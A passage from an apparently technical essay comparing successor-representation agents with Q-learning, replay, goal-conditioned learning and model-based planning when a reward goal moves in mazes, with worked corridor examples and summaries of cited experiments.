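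This guarantee only means that the agent will do at least as well on the new goal as the stored policy would. With a random-walk matrix, the agent will do no worse than if it wandered at random. The guarantee can be useless with an old-policy matrix, because the old policy may never go near the new goal.

In *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026) prove that if there is a single positive reward and each action has only one possible outcome, the greedy agent reaches the goal from every state where the stored policy could reach it. Away from the goal there is no immediate reward, so V(s) is γ times an average of the next states' values. The best next state must therefore have a value of at least V(s)/γ. The values along the agent's path grow by at least a factor of 1/γ each step, and since they can't grow forever, the agent must reach the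 goal.

In the corridor, gamma is 0.5, so each step must at least double the value. The actual values, 2/15, 6/15 and 22/15, grow faster than that. The proof also limits the length of the trip. The goal's value is 11 times that of square 3, and four doublings would multiply the value by 16, so the agent needs at most three steps to get from square 3 to the goal, and it took two.

The limit is loose when gamma is close to 1, and the proof doesn't show that the route is the shortest. A random walker often wanders into side rooms, so in some mazes its values can be higher along a longer route with fewer places to wander off. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues note that greedy actions are not optimal in general, although their agents stayed close to the maximum return in an 84-square maze every time the goal moved. Madarasz added interior walls to a maze so that a single random-walk matrix would not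 be enough to select the best actions.

Penalties cause worse trouble. Suppose the goal is on square 1 and each visit to square 2 gives a reward of −0.5, so that w = (1, −0.5, 0). The values under the random walk are (19, −3, −1)/15. A greedy agent on square 3 compares −3/15 for moving left with −1/15 for staying, so it stays there forever and earns nothing. Crossing square 2 and remaining on square 1 would be worth 0.25. The matrix undervalues the crossing because it predicts visits under the random walk, which lingers on square 2 and doesn't stay at the goal. The policy improvement theorem still holds, since earning nothing is better than the −1/15 that the random walk would earn. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues warn that a greedy agent can get trapped in this way when positive and negative rewards occur together.

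### The arithmetic of a decision

To compute the value of one state, the agent multiplies one row of M by w. In a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, it needs at most four such values per decision, or 400 multiplications. If there is a single goal, it only looks up four numbers.

A model-based planner's repeated passes are called value iteration. Each pass through this grid updates 400 action values. Without interior walls, a reward in one corner takes 19 passes, or 7,600 updates, to affect the value of the opposite corner.

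This comparison, in which value iteration takes about 19 times as much computation, isn't quite fair. A planner that stores the results does this work only once for each new goal, and it gets values for the best policy on every square. To get values for every square, a successor agent has to compute all of Mw, which takes 10,000 multiplications for an arbitrary reward vector. It saves work if it evaluates only the squares it is about to step to, or if there is a single goal and it can copy a column of 100 numbers. Even then, a planner with a map of an ordinary maze can work outwards from the goal and find every shortest distance in about 400 checks. In a maze this small, speed should not determine the choice of method.

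The savings look much larger in *Successor Representation Active Inference* (Millidge and Buckley, 2022). Active inference is a neuroscience theory in which agents choose actions they expect to lead to preferred observations and reduce their uncertainty. The standard version evaluates whole sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With four actions and seven steps, there are 16,384. Millidge and Buckley's successor agent instead inverts a matrix once, and after that each decision takes little computation. In tests on square grids, the inversion made the successor agent slower when the grid was small, but the standard agent's computation grew exponentially on larger grids. The standard agent planned only seven steps ahead, so it couldn't solve the larger grids.

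But evaluating every sequence takes more computation than most other ways to plan. Value iteration also avoids the exponential growth, because it computes each state's value once per pass, however many sequences lead through that state.

### Latent learning in simulation

Russek and colleagues tested the whole procedure on their grid version of Tolman's latent learning task, a maze of hallways within a 10 by 10 grid. The agent first explored the maze at random for 25,000 steps and learned M by the temporal-difference rule. They then put a reward of 10 on one square, placed the agent there 20 times, and let it take one step each time. This taught the agent what the square was worth without it travelling any route to the reward. They then computed the values and checked whether greedy actions would take the agent from the original starting square to the reward.

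The agents took the shortest path to the rewarded square on the first test. They could do this because the only new information was in the reward weights, w, and the successor matrix, M, already contained how strongly each square in the maze led to the rewarded one.

The comparison agent learned state values by temporal-difference learning. Russek and colleagues also let it look one step ahead and compare the values of neighbouring squares, but it still failed. The 20 placements had changed only the value of the rewarded square, so looking ahead helped only right beside the reward. They tried a wide range of learning rates and other settings, and the agent failed with all of them.

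The result is convincing evidence that the two methods differ, but the test was easy for the successor agent. There was no earlier reward to erase, the agent didn't have to search for the new one, and its matrix came from a long random walk rather than from trips to another goal. Russek and colleagues also judged success by the median value of each square over 500 runs, which removes much of the noise in individual matrices, so their result doesn't show how often a single agent would have got the whole route right.

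### One matrix, many goals

In *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, Rangarajan and Rao (2026) re-used one successor matrix for a series of goals and found that learning errors matter more over long distances. They compared two agents. The flat agent computes values from an ordinary successor matrix. The hierarchical agent also uses this matrix to group squares into regions, which are often rooms. It then learns a policy for getting from each region to the entrance of the next, and a second, much smaller successor matrix over the regions. To reach a distant goal, it first chooses a sequence of regions, and it uses the ordinary matrix to navigate only once it is in the region containing the goal.

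In a four-room grid, both successor agents re-planned immediately whenever the goal moved, while a Q-learning agent needed substantial retraining. Rangarajan and Rao assume that the agent knows its goal, so they gave the successor agents each new goal, whereas the Q-learning agent had to find it by experience.

The two successor agents differed in PointMaze, a set of simulated mazes in which the agent moves a ball by applying forces. Rangarajan and Rao divided each maze into small squares and the forces into eight directions. The agents learned each maze once and then had to reach five or six different goals without further learning.

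| Maze | Squares (approx.) | Training episodes | Goals reached, hierarchical agent | Goals reached, flat agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 220 | 1,500 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Medium | 416 | 5,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Large | 736 | 25,000 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Rangarajan and Rao blame discounting for the flat agent's failures. Gamma was 0.95, so a reward keeps 54% of its value over 12 squares, 0.6% over 100 and 0.05% over 150. Far from the goal, neighbouring squares therefore have almost the same value. Millidge and Buckley had the same problem on their larger grids and avoided it by setting gamma to 5 in the formula for M. This made the differences larger, but the sum of discounted visits no longer converges, so the entries of M are no longer visit counts.

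Discounting can't be the whole explanation, because even a tiny difference is enough to rank two squares if the matrix is exact. The flat agent's learned matrix must also have had errors larger than the differences it needed to detect. Results from another of Rangarajan and Rao's mazes, a winding path on a 9 by 9 grid, fit this account. The flat agent did learn to reach the goal there, but it needed about ten times as many training episodes as the hierarchical agent.

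The rewards in PointMaze may have made these errors more harmful. The goal gave a reward of 100 and every other square gave a reward of −1. In an exact matrix, all rows have the same sum, 20 for this gamma, so the penalty lowers every value equally and does not affect the route. But Rangarajan and Rao note that in their learned matrices, the rows of rarely visited squares have smaller sums. The penalty then lowers the values of those squares by less, which makes them look better than they are. Far from the goal, this false advantage could easily outweigh the small contribution from the goal's reward.

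The hierarchical agent avoids most of this because it never has to compare values across the whole maze. The goal is only a few regions away in the small matrix, and each entrance is close to the squares from which the agent heads for it. In the U-shaped maze, it made 4 planning decisions, compared with 135 for the flat agent. That ratio overstates the savings in movement and computation, since each of the 4 decisions starts a stored policy that the agent follows for many steps.

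## What Q-learning has to unlearn, and how large the difference is

In the corridor, the successor agent reached its moved goal in two steps because it could replace its reward vector. Q-learning stores only action values, so it has no reward vector to replace. On real steps, it corrects an action's value only when the agent takes that action.

### Twenty-three steps to a goal two squares away

Suppose a Q-learning agent has fully learned the corridor with the goal on square 3. Its values for left and right are 0.25 and 0.5 on square 1, 0.25 and 1 on square 2, and 1.5 and 2 on square 3. The goal then moves to square 1 while the agent is on square 3. Gamma and the learning rate are both 0.5, and the agent always takes the greedy action, going right on ties.

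The agent first pushes right, against the wall, and receives no reward. The update moves Q(3, right) halfway from 2 towards 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it falls to 1.5. That ties with Q(3, left), so the agent pushes right again and Q(3, right) falls to 1.125. On step 3 the agent goes left, and Q(3, left) falls to 1. But on square 2, Q(2, right) is still 1 and Q(2, left) is only 0.25, so the agent goes back to the old goal.

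It keeps doing this. The table shows what happens each time it steps right from square 2.

| Step | Best value on square 3 | Q(2, right) after the step | Q(2, left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.13 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 13 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 19 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Left becomes the better move on square 2 after step 19. By then the agent is back on square 3, so it pushes against the wall twice more, returns to square 2 on step 22, and reaches square 1 on step 23.

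The value of going left from square 2 can't rise in the meantime, because the agent doesn't go left from there until Q(2, right) falls below 0.25. This takes six corrections because the corrections themselves use outdated values. Each one moves Q(2, right) towards half the best value on square 3, which is also too high. A push against the wall lowers Q(3, right) by only a quarter, because it moves the value towards half of itself. If both values on square 3 had been zero from the start, three corrections would have been enough.

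A higher learning rate helps, but even with a learning rate of 1 the agent needs 10 steps. An agent that tosses a coin for every move gets from square 3 to square 1 in 6 steps on average, so for this trip the old values are worse than no values.

The agent also doesn't stay at the new goal, square 1, once it gets there. Its table still gives 0.5 for stepping right and 0.25 for pushing left, which would keep it in place, so it steps right. It then moves back and forth between squares 1 and 2, collecting the reward on every other move. Because it never pushes left, it never learns that staying would be better. Only random exploration would correct this.

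### Knowing where the goal is

Showing the agent the new goal in advance doesn't shorten the trip. Suppose someone keeps the agent on square 1 until it has learned that pushing left there is worth 2, and then puts it back on square 3. Every decision in the trace depends on the four values for squares 2 and 3, and the visit hasn't changed any of them. The agent therefore makes the same 22 moves and again arrives on step 23. The visit helps only after the agent arrives, because it now stays on square 1.

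After the same visit, a successor agent with a random-walk matrix needs only three unrewarded moments on square 3 before it walks straight to square 1. If it is given the new reward vector, it needs none.

But if the purely greedy successor agent is told nothing about the new goal, it does worse than Q-learning. Each unrewarded moment on square 3 halves the reward entry for that square, which never quite reaches zero. Since this is the only positive entry, halving it halves all the values and leaves their order unchanged, so the agent keeps pushing against the wall. The Q-learning agent's stored values don't all fall at the same rate, so it eventually moves somewhere new and finds the goal. Its 23 steps include searching for the goal as well as unlearning, so a comparison in which only the successor agent knows the new goal counts search steps for Q-learning alone.

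### Shifted goals and opposite corners

*Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert, Tellex and Littman, 2017) compares a successor learner with fitted Q-iteration, a form of Q-learning that updates its values from batches of transitions. Both learners had to find out for themselves where the goal had moved. The environment was an open 10 by 10 grid in which 5% of moves slipped sideways. Entering the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and gamma was 0.9. Both learners had a separate entry for every combination of square and action, so neither had to approximate. Fitted Q-iteration therefore had 400 action values, while the successor learner had 160,000 successor entries and 400 reward weights.

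In the first experiment, the goal stayed in one corner, and both learners chose a random action 30% of the time. Both learned short routes, but the successor learner took longer. Lehnert and colleagues explain that the successor learner has to learn a full reward model before its action values are useful.

In the second experiment, the start and the goal shifted by one square every 400 episodes and cycled through three positions. The successor learner was again slower at first, but after each shift its episodes lengthened much less than those of fitted Q-iteration. It also did much better when it kept its successor entries after a shift than when it started from scratch.

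In the third experiment, the goal moved to the next of the four corners every 100 episodes, and the agent always started in the opposite corner, at least 18 steps away. Averaged over the whole run, including the slow start, episodes took 34.50 steps for the successor learner and 99.46 for fitted Q-iteration. The difference of about 65 steps per episode adds up to about 6,500 steps over the 100 episodes the goal spends in each corner.

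After every goal move, both learners in this experiment went back to choosing all their actions at random. The share of random actions then declined towards 10%, staying above 30% for about the first 30 episodes. When Lehnert and colleagues fixed the share at 30% instead, the successor learner mastered only the first corner. It hit the time limit on each new one, though it solved the task easily when a goal like the first returned. They attribute this failure to successor entries built around the first route. The test also differed from the successful one in that the goal moved every 400 episodes instead of every 100, and episodes ended after 200 steps instead of 4,000, which left the agent much less time to find a distant goal. They report this test only for the successor learner, so it doesn't show whether fitted Q-iteration would have succeeded.

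The learning rates differed between the learners and from one experiment to the next.

| Experiment | Fitted Q-iteration | Successor entries | Reward weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| One-square shifts | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| One-square shifts, successor learner restarted from scratch | none | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Four corners | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Tuning each learner separately is reasonable, since the best rate for one may not suit the other, but it weakens two of the comparisons. In the shift experiment, the successor entries had a hundredth of their usual learning rate, which would protect them from being overwritten but could also account for some of the slow start. In the comparison between the successor learner that kept its entries and the one that discarded them, both learning rates also differed tenfold, so keeping the entries may not explain the whole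 gap between the curves.

A more serious problem is that the successor learner discarded the old goal at a shift by setting its reward weights to zero, while fitted Q-iteration kept all its outdated values. Lehnert and colleagues did not test a Q-learner that also reset its values.

### Stronger rivals in the corridor

Plain Q-learning with outdated values is about the weakest baseline available. The next table compares it with several other baselines in the corridor. Each agent starts on square 3 after the goal has moved to square 1, and each has already learned the corridor as well as its method allows.

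| Agent | What it must know about the move | Work before the first step | Steps to square 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, old values | nothing | none | 23 |
| Q-learning, reset to zero | that the goal has moved | none | 6 on average |
| Q-learning with replay | the new rewards | 18 updates | 2 |
| Goal-conditioned Q-learning | which square is the goal | none | 2 |
| Model-based planning | the new rewards | 18 updates | 2 |
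| Successor matrix | the new rewards | reading one column | 2 |

Resetting the Q-learning agent's six values to zero leaves it with nothing to unlearn. If it breaks ties at random, it then wanders like the coin-tossing agent until it finds the reward. If it always broke ties to the right, it would push against the wall forever. A reset therefore removes the part of the successor agent's advantage that comes from the Q-learning agent's outdated values, but leaves the part that comes from knowing the maze.

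A reset Q-learner has to find its first reward by moving at random, which can take many steps. In the winding 9 by 9 maze that Rangarajan and Rao used, an agent moving at random never reached the goal within 250 steps and reached it within 1,000 steps in only 12.1% of attempts.

Whether a reset helps also depends on how far the goal has moved. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes continued training from old values as effective when two tasks are similar but harmful when they are dissimilar. Its method uses a statistical test to choose a starting point for each new task, and a random set of values is one of the candidates. *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a Q-learner that reset at every task change did worst. One that kept its values did better but adapted slowly,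 because it first had to overcome the bias in them. The fastest method split its value estimate into a permanent part and a part for the current task, and readjusted within five episodes of a change. However, it relied on an input feature that was correlated with the reward, which a maze won't usually provide. Since neither version of plain Q-learning always performs better, a fair test should include both.

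An agent that has stored its transitions can correct its values without moving, by replaying those transitions with the new rewards. In the corridor, suppose the agent starts from the outdated values and replays all six moves with a learning rate of 1. After two passes, left is the better move on squares 1 and 2, and the moves on square 3 are tied. After a third pass, left is better everywhere, and the agent walks straight to the goal. Russek and colleagues note that enough replay between real steps can produce estimates comparable to those of explicit planning.

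Replay thus removes the successor agent's advantage in steps, but the successor agent still needs less computation. Plain Q-learning is also a poor baseline for learning speed in general. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gave several agents 3,000 steps in a maze whose barrier moved partway through. Plain Q-learning reached the goal 3.5 times on average. Dyna, Sutton's method for replaying stored transitions, reached it 39.2 times with 5 replays per step and 52.0 times with 50. The goal stayed fixed in this test, but Dyna gained most of its lead before the barrier moved.

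The replayed rewards have to be correct, though. A stored transition records where a move led, which is still true after the goal moves, and the reward it received, which may be out of date. An agent that replays old rewards keeps learning the route to the old goal. Emptying the store at every change is simple, but it also discards the agent's record of the maze. If the agent has the new rewards, it is better to keep the transitions and replace only the rewards. A successor agent needs the same new rewards for its reward vector.

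**Goal-conditioned Q-learning** goes further and learns the values for every possible goal in advance. The agent keeps a table Q(s,a,g), where g is the goal, and uses each move to update the values for all goals. Suppose it pushes against the left-hand wall while its goal is square 3. It gets no reward, but the same push would have earned 1 if the goal had been square 1, so the agent uses a reward of 1 when it updates the values for square 1. This is called relabelling. Leslie Kaelbling proposed the table version in 1993, and *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes updating every goal as the best use of a single transition when the number of goals is finite and known.

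When the goal moves, the agent looks up the values for a different g. For the corridor, the goal-conditioned table needs 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 numbers, as many as a successor matrix with a separate row for each action. The table also has the advantage that its values are those of the best route to each goal, not of whatever policy the agent was following, because Q-learning takes the maximum over the next actions. There seems to be little reason to prefer the successor matrix for a goal that moves from square to square.

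The matrix's advantage is that its columns can be added. If squares 1 and 3 both hold a reward of 1, the random-walk matrix gives square 2 a value of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which is what a coin-tossing agent would collect. Adding the goal-conditioned values gives 1 + 1 = 2, but an agent can collect at most 1 because it can't stay at both ends. A goal-conditioned agent would need a separate entry for this combination of rewards, while the successor agent can evaluate any combination under its stored policy.

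Goal-conditioned learning also requires the reward that each move would have earned under every goal. These rewards are easy to work out in a maze, but updating the values for every goal can take a lot of computation. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network that outputs values for all goals together. With 512 goals in a survival game, training was 34% slower than when updating a single goal, but still 264 times faster than when relabelling every transition separately for each goal. The shared network did well on hard goals but sometimes did worse than ordinary goal-conditioned learning on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to the network having to compute values for all the goals before the relevant one is specified, and they fixed it by training a second, ordinary network alongside the first.

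A model-based planner that starts from values of zero also needs three passes in the corridor, or 18 updates, before every greedy action points left. It takes no more steps than the successor agent, and it finds the best policy even where a random-walk matrix would give a worse one.

Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, compared a temporal-difference learner, a successor agent and a model-based agent in a small grid bordered by a cliff. At episode 40 the goal moved, and its old location began to give a penalty of 5. Jensen updated the reward functions of the model-based and successor agents to match, and both adapted rapidly. The temporal-difference learner received no update and lagged behind. The model-based agent had learned the grid's transitions from experience, whereas the other two knew from the start where each move would lead. The experiment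 therefore doesn't show that the successor agent has an advantage over planning, only over the temporal-difference learner. In the original task, Jensen's planner, which searched through possible paths at every decision, needed fewer episodes than Q-learning but took far longer to run.

### Goal switching in 2026

Côté-Gauthier and colleagues ran a longer test in November 2026. Their 84-square maze had two goals that alternated every 250,000 steps, and they ran each agent five times for a million steps. They built their own agents from eigenvectors of a random walk, which let them compute the long-run predictions directly and learn only the reward weights. These agents received no signal that the goal had moved; they kept their old reward weights and still chose 10% of their actions at random. Their return dipped only briefly at each switch.

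They compared these agents with DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, and with SimpleSF, a network that learns successor features from images. Both lost most of their return every time the goal moved. The SimpleSF result is more informative because that network also separates predictions from reward weights. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues explain that SimpleSF has to reorganize its features and its value estimates at the same time. Separating predictions from reward weights therefore doesn't guarantee fast re-planning if the predictions have to change with the task.

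The size of the gap is less meaningful because the agents did not have the same information. One of the eigenvector agents started with a complete description of the maze, built from a million-step random walk, and the other was told which square it was on, while DQN and SimpleSF saw only images. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues say the comparison should be read "as a bound rather than as a head-to-head result".

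The agents' settings also differed in other ways. DQN and SimpleSF cleared their stored transitions at every switch, did not resume learning for 5,000 steps, and then updated their networks every 16 steps. The eigenvector agents updated their reward weights on every step, with a learning rate 300 times the one SimpleSF used for its reward weights. The features have different scales, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but slow reward learning may explain some of the cases where SimpleSF did worse. An ordinary tabular Q-learning agent that was also given its current square would have been a more informative comparison.

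In Rangarajan and Rao's four-room test, from April 2026, only the successor agents re-planned at once when the goal moved. The Q-learner, which used a table, kept its old values and had to find the new goal by itself. In their winding maze, where the goal stayed fixed, Q-learning did better than the flat successor agent, which had no hierarchy of regions. The hierarchical agent did much better than either and reached the goal consistently after about 750 episodes.

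Both 2026 experiments found a difference in the same direction as Lehnert and colleagues did. None of these results gives a figure that would apply to another maze, because the size of the difference depends on which agents know the new goal, how fast each agent learns, and which form of Q-learning is used for comparison.

### When the slower start pays for itself

If the successor agent learns more slowly at first and loses less at each move, the number of moves decides which agent comes out ahead. Let B be the number of steps an agent needs to learn its first goal, and L the number of steps it loses each time the goal moves, with subscripts S for the successor agent and Q for Q-learning. After k moves, the successor agent has used fewer steps in total if

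B_S + kL_S < B_Q + kL_Q

If L_Q is larger than L_S, this is the same as

k > (B_S − B_Q) / (L_Q − L_S)

In the corridor, Q-learning takes 23 steps to reach a goal that is two steps away, so it loses 21 steps. A successor agent that receives the new reward vector loses none. If learning its matrix took 210 more steps than Q-learning needed for the first goal, the successor agent would make up the difference after the goal had moved ten times in this way. When nobody announces the goal's moves, both agents also have to search for it. If they search equally well, this adds the same amount to L_S and L_Q, so the break-even point stays the same, but the successor agent's advantage is a smaller proportion of the total.

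If the goal never moves, k is zero and the agent that starts faster does better. Plain Q-learning started faster in the first experiment of Lehnert and colleagues and in the comparison with Rangarajan and Rao's flat agent. In the four-corner experiment, the successor learner had more than made up for its slow start by the end of the run, since its average of 34.50 steps includes that start. A successor agent may also never catch up. If its matrix is too inaccurate to guide it across the maze, or leads it back to an old goal, L_S can equal or exceed L_Q, and further goal moves don't help.

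The successor agent can sometimes prepare by exploring before there is any reward, but Q-learning can't make use of that time. Ducarouge and Sigaud (2017), in *The Successor Representation as a model of behavioural flexibility*, simulated Blodgett's latent learning experiment. Their model-free agent, a close relative of Q-learning, learned the route once the food appeared but gained nothing from the earlier, unrewarded days. If exploration before the reward isn't counted, B_S covers only what the successor agent still has to learn after the reward appears, and that agent can be ahead of Q-learning before the goal moves.

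The slow start can be avoided even when every step counts. The bounds of Ridel and Cohen and the earlier *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) both imply that an agent that only expects its goal to move need not explore much more than one with a single known goal. Preparing for every possible reward function takes an extra factor of S in the tabular setting, but Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) show in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* that this factor disappears in environments where a limited number of features describes the transitions and rewards linearly.

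In principle, an agent could be ready for all its possible goals about as soon as it is ready for the first, and so come out ahead the first time the goal moves. This doesn't particularly favor the successor matrix, because the exploration method of Jin and colleagues passes its data to an ordinary planner, such as value iteration, and then handles any number of reward functions.

Tests of such preparation rarely involve moving the goal repeatedly. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review, notes that methods of this kind usually have a separate phase without rewards, followed by a test on a new reward in an unchanged environment. It also calls for evidence that the earlier experience lets the agent act well sooner than it otherwise could, rather than just evidence of rapid improvement once the reward appears. To apply the break-even condition, an experimenter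 would have to count every step of preparation and then move the goal many times.

The difference also depends on whether the goals are new. In these experiments, the three positions, four corners and two alternating goals were all repeated. A Q-learner that kept a separate table for each goal, and knew which goal was current, would have to learn each one only once. For the 84-square maze with two goals, it would store 672 numbers and have nothing to unlearn after the first two tasks. In a comparison with such an agent, k in the formula should count only moves to places where the goal has never been.

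## When the old route is built into the matrix

A goal that moves to a place where it has never been is also the hardest case for a successor matrix. The method's main limit is that the matrix predicts visits only for the policy the agent followed while learning it. If the agent has spent its time walking to one goal, the entries for places off that route are small or zero.

### Zeros on the way back

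The corridor agent that always steps right has a matrix with rows (1, 0.5, 0.5), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2). When the goal moves to square 1, the agent changes its reward vector to (1, 0, 0), and the values of the three squares become (1, 0, 0). These values are correct for the stored policy, since an agent that always steps right from square 2 or 3 will never reach square 1. But they don't help the agent leave square 3, because stepping left and pushing against the wall both lead to a value of 0. If the agent breaks ties to the right, it stays in square 3 forever.

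If the agent breaks ties at random, it soon reaches square 2, and from there it moves to the neighboring square, which has a value of 1. It gets there quickly only because the corridor is short. In a corridor of ten squares, every square from 2 to 10 has a value of 0, so the agent wanders at random until it reaches square 2. Starting from square 10, it takes 73 steps on average to reach square 1, instead of 9.

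Moving the goal a short distance does much less harm. If the goal moves from square 3 to square 2, the values are (0.5, 1, 0), and the agent walks to square 2 from either end.

Madarasz writes that such a matrix still implicitly encodes the old rewards, so the agent may keep visiting old reward locations or take poor routes to new ones. Lehnert and colleagues blamed the same dependence when their successor learner failed on goals in new corners.

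A few random moves during training remove the zeros. Suppose the agent in the three-square corridor stepped right 90% of the time and left 10% of the time while learning its matrix. With the goal on square 1, the exact values for squares 1, 2 and 3 are about 1.08, 0.056 and 0.005, and a greedy agent walks straight to the goal. This agrees with the guarantee that Côté-Gauthier and colleagues proved. A learned matrix is less dependable, because its errors can easily be larger than an entry as small as 0.005.

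The agent has a harder choice if the old reward stays in place. Suppose square 3 still gives a reward of 1 per moment and square 1 begins to give x. For an agent on square 3, staying is worth 2 and moving to square 1 permanently is worth 1 + 0.5x, so it should leave if x is greater than 2. A greedy agent with an exact matrix may stay until x is much greater than that.

| Policy stored in the matrix | The agent leaves square 3 if square 1 pays |
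|---|---|
| Always left | more than 2, which is correct |
| Coin toss | more than 4 |
| Right 90% of the time | more than 20 |
| Always right | no amount is enough |

The values are calculated as if the agent will return to the stored policy after its next step. With the 90% policy, a step left to square 2 looks like a short detour, because the agent expects to go straight back to square 3. Even the random-walk matrix gives the wrong answer when x is between 2 and 4.

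### A larger reward off the route

Russek and colleagues tested this kind of choice in a 10 by 10 grid maze and called it policy revaluation. Each agent first completed the latent learning task, with the reward at R1. It then made 20 trips to R1, starting alternately from two squares, S1 and S2. These trips led away from the bottom right corner, R2. The experimenters then put a reward of 20, twice the one at R1, at R2 and again placed the agent at the reward to learn about it. The agent had now learned R2's value but had never made a rewarded trip there.

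An agent that learned its matrix by temporal-difference learning still headed from S1 to R1. So did an agent that stored one-step transitions and recomputed its whole matrix by inversion before each decision. Both agents failed regardless of their learning rates or other settings. A model-based planner can solve the task.

The recomputing agent failed despite its accurate map because the inversion also needs a policy, which the agent estimated from its own past choices. The learning rate was 0.1, so an action that the agent passed over on ten consecutive visits to a square lost about 65% of its estimated probability. As the agent repeated its trips to R1, this estimate moved away from random exploration and towards the route to R1, so inverting the matrix again reproduced that route.

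Russek and colleagues imposed this restriction deliberately. They assumed that the brain predicts future visits before it brings in information about reward, so it can't use the rewards to choose which policy to predict. A computer program without this restriction can compute a matrix, find the greedy actions, compute a new matrix for those actions, and repeat until the actions stop changing. This procedure is policy iteration, a standard planning method that finds the best policy, but it requires recomputing the matrix, which storing it was meant to avoid.

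### Replaying towards the best action

Russek and colleagues' remedy, SR-Dyna, makes the correction between decisions. It stores a row for each combination of state and action, written H(sa,·), and each row predicts visits to other state–action pairs. After a change, the agent replays stored transitions from s to s′ and applies the rule

H(sa,·) ← H(sa,·) + α [1ₛₐ + γH(s′a\*,·) − H(sa,·)]

Here 1ₛₐ counts the present state and action, and a\* is the action in s′ with the highest value under the current reward weights. SR-Dyna uses a\*, as Q-learning does, whereas the ordinary rule would use the action the agent took next.

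The corridor shows how this works, if we count visits to squares only. Suppose the always-right agent has also tried stepping left on each square. Its row for a step left from square 2 is (0.5, 1.25, 0.25), and its row for a step right from there is (0, 1, 1). With the goal on square 1, these actions are worth 0.5 and 0, so a\* on square 2 is left. The agent now replays the step from square 3 to square 2 with a learning rate of 1. The row for that step becomes

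(0, 0, 1) + 0.5 × (0.5, 1.25, 0.25) = (0.25, 0.625, 1.125)

Replaying one transition has raised the value of a step left from square 3 from 0 to 0.25, while a push to the right is still worth 0.

With more replay, the rows for stepping left from the three squares approach (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 1), which are the visits of an agent that always goes left. The table contains no rewards, but every update used the reward vector to choose a\*, so the table now depends on the new goal as much as it once depended on the old one. If the goal moves back to square 3, the rows for both actions on square 1 have a 0 for that square, so the agent is stuck at the left-hand end until it replays its transitions again.

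In the policy revaluation task, SR-Dyna replayed 10,000 samples after learning about R2, and its values then favored the shortest path to the larger reward. With 10 samples, it failed this task but could still solve the latent learning task. Dyna with ordinary Q-learning also solved both tasks with 10,000 samples, but failed both with 10.

A 10 by 10 grid has at most 400 combinations of square and action, so 10,000 samples replay each combination at least 25 times on average. With each sample, SR-Dyna can change a row of up to 400 numbers, while Dyna changes only one. If the agent has time for this much replay, Dyna can reach the new goal with far less arithmetic. SR-Dyna is more useful when time is short, because it can still respond to the reward changes that its old matrix can handle.

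### When a random walk picks the longer route

An agent could avoid using a matrix built under its old policy by keeping the random-walk matrix from before it had a goal. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) note that a random-walk matrix would pass a simple version of the policy revaluation test, but that it is easy to construct choices on which a successor matrix for any fixed policy, including a random one, fails.

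Suppose one door leads to a room with two exits, worth 10 and 0, and another leads to a room with two exits worth 6 each. Without discounting for delay, a random walker averages 5 behind the first door and 6 behind the second. A greedy agent that uses these averages as its values chooses the second door and gets 6, although it could have gotten 10 behind the first.

Even so, a random walk is often good enough. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) proves that in a corridor of five squares with a goal at one end, the random policy's values never rise as the agent moves away from the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied environments in which acting greedily on the random policy's action values is optimal. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic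 Environments* (2023) reports a similar result for environments with "sticky" actions, where the agent's previous action sometimes repeats by chance. Acting greedily on the random policy's values approximately solved more than half of these environments, and a few passes of value iteration starting from those values solved many more.

A maze with side branches shows what can go wrong with a single goal. From the start S, one route reaches the goal G in two steps, through a junction A. The other takes three steps, through B and C. A also has four dead-end branches, each one square long, while B and C have none. The random walker chooses each passage out of a square with equal probability.

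Let h(s) be the average of γ raised to the number of steps the walker takes to reach G from s, with h(G) = 1. Each walk to G consists of a first arrival followed by any later visits, so M(s,G) = h(s) × M(G,G). The scores h therefore rank the squares in the same order as G's column of the successor matrix. They satisfy

h(S) = γ [½h(A) + ½h(B)]

h(A) = γ [⅙ + ⅙h(S) + ⅔γh(A)]

h(B) = γ [½h(S) + ½h(C)]

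h(C) = γ [½h(B) + ½]

The last term for A covers the four dead ends, each of which sends the walker back to A one step later.

| Square | Shortest distance to G | Average random walk to G | Score, gamma 0.5 | Score, gamma 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 step | 10.4 steps | 0.105 | 0.468 |
| B | 2 steps | 9.2 steps | 0.079 | 0.500 |

At gamma 0.9, the greedy agent steps from S to B and takes the longer route. At gamma 0.5, it steps to A and takes the shorter one. The choice switches at a gamma of about 0.717.

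One pass of value iteration corrects the agent's choice in this example. If the agent uses the best next square instead of the average over next squares, A is worth 0.9 at gamma 0.9 and B is worth about 0.61, so it chooses A. But the agent needs a one-step map to make this correction, which means it has started planning.

### What a smaller gamma does

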